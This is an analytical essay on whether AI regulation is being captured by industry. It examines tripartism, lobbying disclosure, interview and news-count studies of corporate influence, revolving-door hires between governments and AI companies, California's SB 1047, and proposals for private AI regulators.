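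A better test would compare successive drafts with what each participant had asked for, and when. If a requirement survived three rounds of working-group discussion but disappeared just after a workshop for companies, that would suggest that the companies' separate access mattered, especially if the experts gave no other reason for the change. Researchers would need minutes of the workshops as well as the written comments.

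The companies also had some bargaining power that didn't depend on meetings, because the code is voluntary and any of them could refuse to sign. This gave the experts a reason to write something companies would accept, and inviting another thousand people would not have changed that.

### More than an invitation

In the early 1990s the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which would give a public interest group a formal place in regulation alongside the regulator and the firm. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. In workplace safety, for example, a trade union could play this role.

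Tripartism makes it harder for a firm to buy a regulator's silence. Suppose a firm would gain $20,000 by hiding a fault and would have to spend $10,000 on favours to keep the regulator quiet. It would still gain $10,000 overall. If a public interest group has seen the same evidence, the firm must keep the group quiet too, and the deal stops being worthwhile once that costs more than $10,000. A group whose members care mainly about safety may refuse any offer.

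A firm could still capture the group, perhaps with donations or flattering access. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for the role, so that a group that becomes too friendly with the firm can lose its place. That gives the group a reason to stay alert, but it may also encourage rivals to attack reasonable compromises to look tougher. Somebody must also choose between the groups, and a captured regulator would probably choose badly.

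Under tripartism, the outside group can expose only what the regulator knows. It would probably not have revealed Boeing's ten-second simulator test, because the FAA did not know about the test. It might have helped in the dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cable, because a group that had seen the FAA experts' objections could have challenged their managers' decision before the aircraft entered service. However, aircraft makers would resist sharing designs with outsiders, and a regulator would need strict confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets.

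Tripartism also assumes that a suitable group exists and can afford to do the work. Many American states pay for such work in utility regulation by funding a consumer advocate, an office that represents households when an electricity or gas company asks to raise its prices. The office employs lawyers and experts who can request the company's records, question its witnesses and appeal against the decision.

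Public funding deals directly with the problem Stigler and Olson described, that large groups are hard to organise. In the light-bulb example, each household did better by letting the others pay for a campaign. A government can collect the money from everyone through taxes or a small charge on bills. The advocate then takes part in every important case, including the dull ones that would never attract donations.

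The arrangement suits price cases because most households want lower bills. Representing "the public" is harder in safety decisions, where some people want a new product quickly and others want more testing. An advocate for customers might also neglect people who never buy the product but could suffer from it. The advocate depends on legislators for its budget, as Congress's technology experts do.

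A cheaper reform is to publish a log of meetings. The US Federal Communications Commission generally requires anyone who lobbies it privately about a pending rule to file a public summary, normally within two business days. Other groups can then see the argument and reply to it. But an American appeals court held in 1977 that agencies do not generally have to disclose contacts made before they publish a proposal. The air pollution records suggest that a log would be most useful in that earlier period. Wagner and colleagues could count those contacts only because the EPA had chosen to record them.

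An early log would also alert public interest groups that work on a rule had begun, which companies often learn when the agency asks them for data. Besides names and dates, the log should include any documents or draft text that a company handed over, apart from genuine trade secrets, because groups need to know what the company said before they can correct it. Groups would also need time to read the log. A consumer advocate with paid engineers could check a company's figures while the agency was still writing the proposal, but a small charity might not have time to open the files.

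## Is AI regulation being captured?

AI has most of the features that make capture likely. Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* for three of them: rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources. These features don't show that capture has happened. Researchers have looked for evidence of it mainly by interviewing experts and counting news reports.

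### What experts thought in 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. Most were with people at American universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups. Two were with current or former congressional staff, and four with people at think tanks in Britain and the EU. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

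They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The final list has 15. The table shows how many interviews some of them came up in.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
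| Information management: withholding facts or sharing them selectively | 9 |
| Status: policymakers defer to people they look up to | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Information overload: sending more than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee | 1 |

Companies can set the agenda without offering favours or making false statements. If they persuade officials that the main question is how to beat China, safety rules start to look like a handicap. If officials focus on the text and images that models produce, they may overlook how police and armies use the same models. One interviewee compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

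Only one interviewee raised information overload, the problem that most worried Wagner. At the time, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so companies had little reason to build a record for a lawsuit.

Some of the experts called the revolving door pervasive in Congress, while others thought it would become serious only once there were rules, when companies would want to hire the people who had written them. One recalled that Microsoft had hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

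Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies already had. Wei and colleagues also warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on.

These interviews are better evidence of the range of methods than of how important each one is, because the sample was small, the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew, and a list can prompt people to mention what is on it. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. Anyone who claims that regulation has been captured must first state what the public interest required, and these experts would not have agreed on that.

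### Why counting news reports cannot measure capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts companies' tactics into 27 patterns and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the EU's AI Act negotiations and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

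The team started with 24,629 search results, kept only those from Reuters, and filtered the titles by a list of words that included "policy" and "rule" but also "OpenAI", "Nvidia" and "Musk". Including those names makes stories about companies more likely to appear in the sample than stories about, say, a civil servant drafting a standard.

Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They settled their differences through discussion and dropped labels that one of them thought the evidence did not support. This is a sensible way to develop a classification, but the total of 249 depends heavily on judgement.

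How often lobbying and the revolving door came up also depended on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of those from Reuters, while the revolving door appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of those from Reuters. The forum's members had been collecting stories about capture, so they found more of it.

Some of the 27 patterns do not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, such as breaking copyright or privacy law, exaggerating what a product can do, and a government repeating industry's arguments. A company that breaks a law is evading regulation rather than turning it to the company's advantage. A government that repeats an industry's argument may believe it.

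Even a perfect count of news reports could not measure how much companies influence policy. Suppose one company holds 50 well-publicised meetings to oppose a bill that passes unchanged, and another stops a bill with a single private phone call. The count would include reports of the unsuccessful meetings but miss the call that stopped a bill. To measure influence, researchers would need to follow a set of decisions, including those that went against the companies, and estimate what officials would have done without the lobbying.

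Birhane and colleagues accept that their results do not establish cause and effect. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but a count of this kind cannot show that it is one. Their list is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for. They also used it to identify ten prominent revolving-door cases, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official owned part of a company while in office.

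### Who has moved, and what the rules allowed

In 2026 OpenAI hired two prominent people from the Trump administration. One of them, Dean Ball, advised the White House on AI from April to August 2025. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes such moves, says in its profile *Dean Ball* that he was the main author of the government's AI Action Plan, which called for deregulation and opposed state AI laws. In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team working on catastrophic risk, legislative proposals and the company's relations with government. He wrote that OpenAI had approached him and that he would keep publishing his own views without its approval.

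Dan Driscoll was US Army Secretary until September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI announced that he would advise it on national security and help its staff understand what security institutions need. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes a business professor who sees the hire as part of a trend of recruiting officials to win government business. The Army buys AI rather than regulating it, so the main worry is favouritism in awarding contracts.

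Paul Christiano's case comes closest to that of a regulator moving to industry. He led AI safety work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small federal body that tests advanced models, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Financial News (2026) reports that he had designed and run government tests of leading companies' models, and that he remained a technical adviser to an office in the Commerce Department. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He said he was joining to help oversee safety, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

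AI companies have hired many Democrats too. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had counted 98 such senior staff by August 2026. Morgan Dwyer, for example, went from planning strategy for a $39 billion chip-manufacturing programme to running policy operations at OpenAI, according to SERC's *Morgan Dwyer Biography* (2025). Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security work in OpenAI's government business, was chief of staff to Driscoll's predecessor, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*. Anthropic's hires include Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser and the first head of the government's AI Safety Institute, according to The Daily Beast.

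The figure of 98 covers officials from any part of the executive branch, whether or not they had worked on AI. It also counts moves to chip makers, venture capital firms and consultancies with AI clients. Because the group searched only for people who had gone into AI, the tracker cannot show whether the industry hires more officials than banking or defence does. Many of these officials also had to find new jobs when the presidency changed hands.

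People have also moved from industry into government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior AI policy adviser. The Revolving Door Project complains that Trump made technology figures special government employees and filled his science council with investors.

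The Biden administration faced a similar complaint about a less direct link. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan under a law that lets universities and other bodies lend staff to the government. Buchanan came from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. Both men had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later supported policies that Anthropic favoured. But Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and had no product on sale until 2023, so a shared donor is weak evidence that anyone was working to benefit the company.

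Former ministers in Britain and France have also taken roles at AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first global AI safety summit as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. eWeek's *Ex-UK Chancellor Osborne Joins OpenAI* describes a growing trend of British politicians joining large technology companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI company Mistral. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently brought up his lobbying for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral.

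The table lists the main limits on each person. For the Americans, these come from general ethics laws, because Trump had revoked Biden's ethics pledge without issuing a new one.

| Person | Move | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | White House to OpenAI after 11 months | If his pay made him senior, he could not lobby his old office until August 2026. The lifetime ban does not normally cover broad policy such as the Action Plan |
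| Dan Driscoll | Army to OpenAI after two months | He cannot lobby the Army for a year. A 2017 defence law probably also bars him from lobbying the Pentagon for two |
| Paul Christiano | Federal testing body to OpenAI's board | While he advises the government, he must stay out of decisions that affect OpenAI. He probably can never lobby it about particular tests he worked on |
| Elizabeth Kelly | AI Safety Institute to Anthropic | Any one-year ban has ended. A lifetime ban probably covers the testing agreement that her institute signed with Anthropic in 2024 |
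| David Sacks | Venture capital to the White House | Conflict-of-interest law applied, but the White House granted him waivers for cryptocurrency and AI |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister to Microsoft and Anthropic after 15 months | He could not lobby the British government for them until two years after leaving office |
| George Osborne | Chancellor to OpenAI after nine years | None, because the two-year British rules had expired |
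| Cédric O | French minister to Mistral within a year or so | For three years, former ministers need clearance for private work, and the authority can attach conditions |

None of the American limits stops Ball or Driscoll from advising OpenAI behind the scenes. Driscoll's job description includes helping OpenAI's staff understand what the military needs.

### What the moves can and cannot prove

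The patent study could detect favouritism because examiners made thousands of similar decisions, some about future employers and some about other firms. Ball's main work in government was a single plan for a whole industry, so nobody can make that comparison.

According to the Revolving Door Project, he strongly opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, before he worked for either the White House or OpenAI. In his newsletter, he says he took the OpenAI job because he and the company's leaders share many objectives. This looks more like OpenAI hiring someone who already agreed with it than changing an official's mind. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described the same practice in universities, where companies promote researchers whose sincere views suit them.

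In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, officials learn from seeing whom a firm has hired before. If AI companies mostly hire officials who sincerely favoured light regulation, those still in government may conclude that favouring it would improve their own job prospects, even if nobody offers them anything. Christiano's appointment suggests the opposite, because he is a public critic of the industry's safety record. One appointment to an unpaid or part-time oversight role may influence ambitious officials less than a series of well-paid policy jobs, but nobody has studied this in AI.

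Hiring former officials does not always win goodwill. A senior administration official attacked Dean Ball's views on regulation within two weeks of his joining OpenAI, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Anthropic's hiring of Biden staff annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI, and the company then looked for a Republican to lead its government relations, Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. By October 2026, Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one to its board, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026). OpenAI has also recruited from both parties for its work on state laws. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) lists Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of Chuck Schumer, among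 the recruits.

In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) calls the revolving door a tool for getting lax regulation and lucrative contracts. But companies also need people who know how government works, and governments need people who know how AI works. Those who listen to former officials have to be able to separate useful expertise from points that serve the officials' new employer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, gave a mixture of both.

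### Do large developers want more rules or fewer?

People who accuse AI companies of capture often disagree about what the companies want. Some think large developers call for safety rules to shut out smaller rivals, as Stigler would have expected. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in a December 2024 interview that the Biden administration had planned to restrict AI to a handful of large companies, and that start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that Sacks made the same charge in March 2026, and added that the officials responsible had since gone to Anthropic.

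Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he has an interest in lighter rules. His former partner Krishnan was advising the next president on AI within weeks. The accusation is the kind of self-serving claim that Yackee found among groups that had lost at the Food and Drug Administration, though it could still be true.

Whether a safety rule shuts out rivals depends on whom it covers. If every developer had to spend $5 million a year on tests, that would take 0.5% of a company's $1 billion budget but 25% of a start-up's $20 million budget. If the rule applied only to developers who spend more than $100 million on a model, the start-up would pay nothing and gain a small advantage.

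One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies had tried to raise the computing-power threshold in the EU's AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and had pressed for a broad exemption for open-source models. This fits an attempt to escape regulation better than an attempt to shut out rivals, because a company that wanted to burden start-ups would try to lower the threshold.

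Most of the experts in that study feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation to limit competition. One said barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another thought companies had no market to protect yet, because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That was a fair point in early 2024 but is much weaker now. The Next Web (2026) described OpenAI's hiring of Ball as part of its preparations for a stock-market debut.

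A large developer could also want a rule that makes its existing practices compulsory. A former congressional staffer suggested that companies might like this because it would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Such a rule could still be good for the public if the practices were good.

The evidence that companies want to weaken or block rules is stronger, though much of it comes from their critics. Wei and colleagues report that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that many companies support regulation in public but much less so in private. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 on federal lobbying about AI and related subjects such as copyright and privacy, plus $660,000 on outside lobbying firms. It lists a federal law that would override state AI laws, known as federal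 pre-emption, among the company's main priorities.

A company might support pre-emption because it wants a weak national law to replace strict state laws, or because it would accept a strict national law to avoid dealing with 50 different ones. The difference shows in what the company proposes to put in place of the state laws.

Officials may also favour light regulation without industry influence. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump won the election. When his officials then cut back AI rules, they were partly doing what he had told voters he would do. As with offshore drilling, this explanation does not involve capture of an agency, though donations may have influenced the promise. Birhane and colleagues point out that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the election.

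### California's SB 1047

Suspicions about motives are easier to test on a single decision, especially one like California's SB 1047, where much of the argument took place in public. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to run safety tests and made them liable for certain harms. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

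Companies got some of what they wanted before the vote. In a public letter, Anthropic had asked for changes, and the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said he had accepted several of them. He dropped a planned state office for advanced AI and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI still opposed it. According to the Revolving Door Project, the company paid one lobbying firm $107,750 in 2024 to work on AI legislation, including this bill. The table applies Carpenter and Moss's three requirements to the amendments and the veto.

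| Requirement | Amendments | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| The public interest required a different decision | Disputed. The new office could have built up public expertise, but Wiener thought the amended bill would still protect the public | Disputed. Newsom objected that the bill covered models because of their size, however risky or harmless their use |
| Policy moved towards the industry | Yes, because developers faced fewer duties | Yes, although the industry was divided |
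| Companies acted to bring this about and had an appreciable effect | Yes. Anthropic asked for changes and Wiener acknowledged making them in response | Companies clearly tried. How much they affected Newsom's decision is unknown |

The amendments are unusually good evidence of influence, because the request, the change and the link between them are all on record. They are much weaker evidence of capture, because a legislator heard a company's case in public and agreed with part of it, and the changes may have made the bill better or worse.

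It is uncertain whether lobbying by AI companies led to Newsom's veto. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also urged him to reject the bill, so he might have done so anyway. His former chief of staff, Ann O'Leary, is now OpenAI's vice president of global policy, but this is not evidence that she had any part in the veto. Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* shows that she worked at that law firm between the two jobs. Records of the governor's meetings and early drafts of his veto message would be more useful evidence.

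The accusation is hardest to prove where it concerns the public interest. An accuser would need a falsifiable claim, such as that developers were skipping tests that cost less than the harm they would prevent. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If those reports reveal dangers that the tests in SB 1047 would have caught, the case against the veto will be stronger. Even then, one veto would not show the repeated pattern that capture requires.

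Federal policy is harder to check. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures in August 2026, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". Secrecy can have good security reasons, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what companies asked for with what they got.

### Would private regulators be harder to capture?

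Ball proposes to avoid capture by not putting a central regulator in charge of overseeing AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he published more than a year before joining OpenAI, he argues that the companies developing advanced AI could become powerful enough to influence their regulator even without corruption.

He also expects pressure from the many established groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. They could press a central regulator to restrict AI for their own protection and call this safety. Carpenter and Moss also allow for this kind of capture.

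Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain some protection from lawsuits when customers misused their models. The government could withdraw the licence of any private body that did its job badly.

This proposal would appeal to AI companies, including Ball's current employer, because it offers them legal protection in exchange for oversight by a body they choose. Their interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, but not to dismiss it. Its main weakness is that developers would prefer the body that is easiest to satisfy, much as a company that hires its own evaluator can replace a strict one.

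Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concede this problem in a similar proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Private regulators would sell their services to AI companies, so the two might collude to cheat on the government's goals. But a government might need to watch only five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and could compare their reports. If one regulator passed nearly every model while the others failed a tenth of them, officials would know which regulator to investigate.

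Others would keep a public regulator but restrict its staff. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license advanced AI models. In their short outline, they called for strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture and the revolving door, but did not specify a cooling-off period or who would enforce one.

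Under either plan, the government would need its own experts. *Regulatory Markets* accepts that overseeing private regulators would require robust funding, even if AI companies paid for most of the testing.
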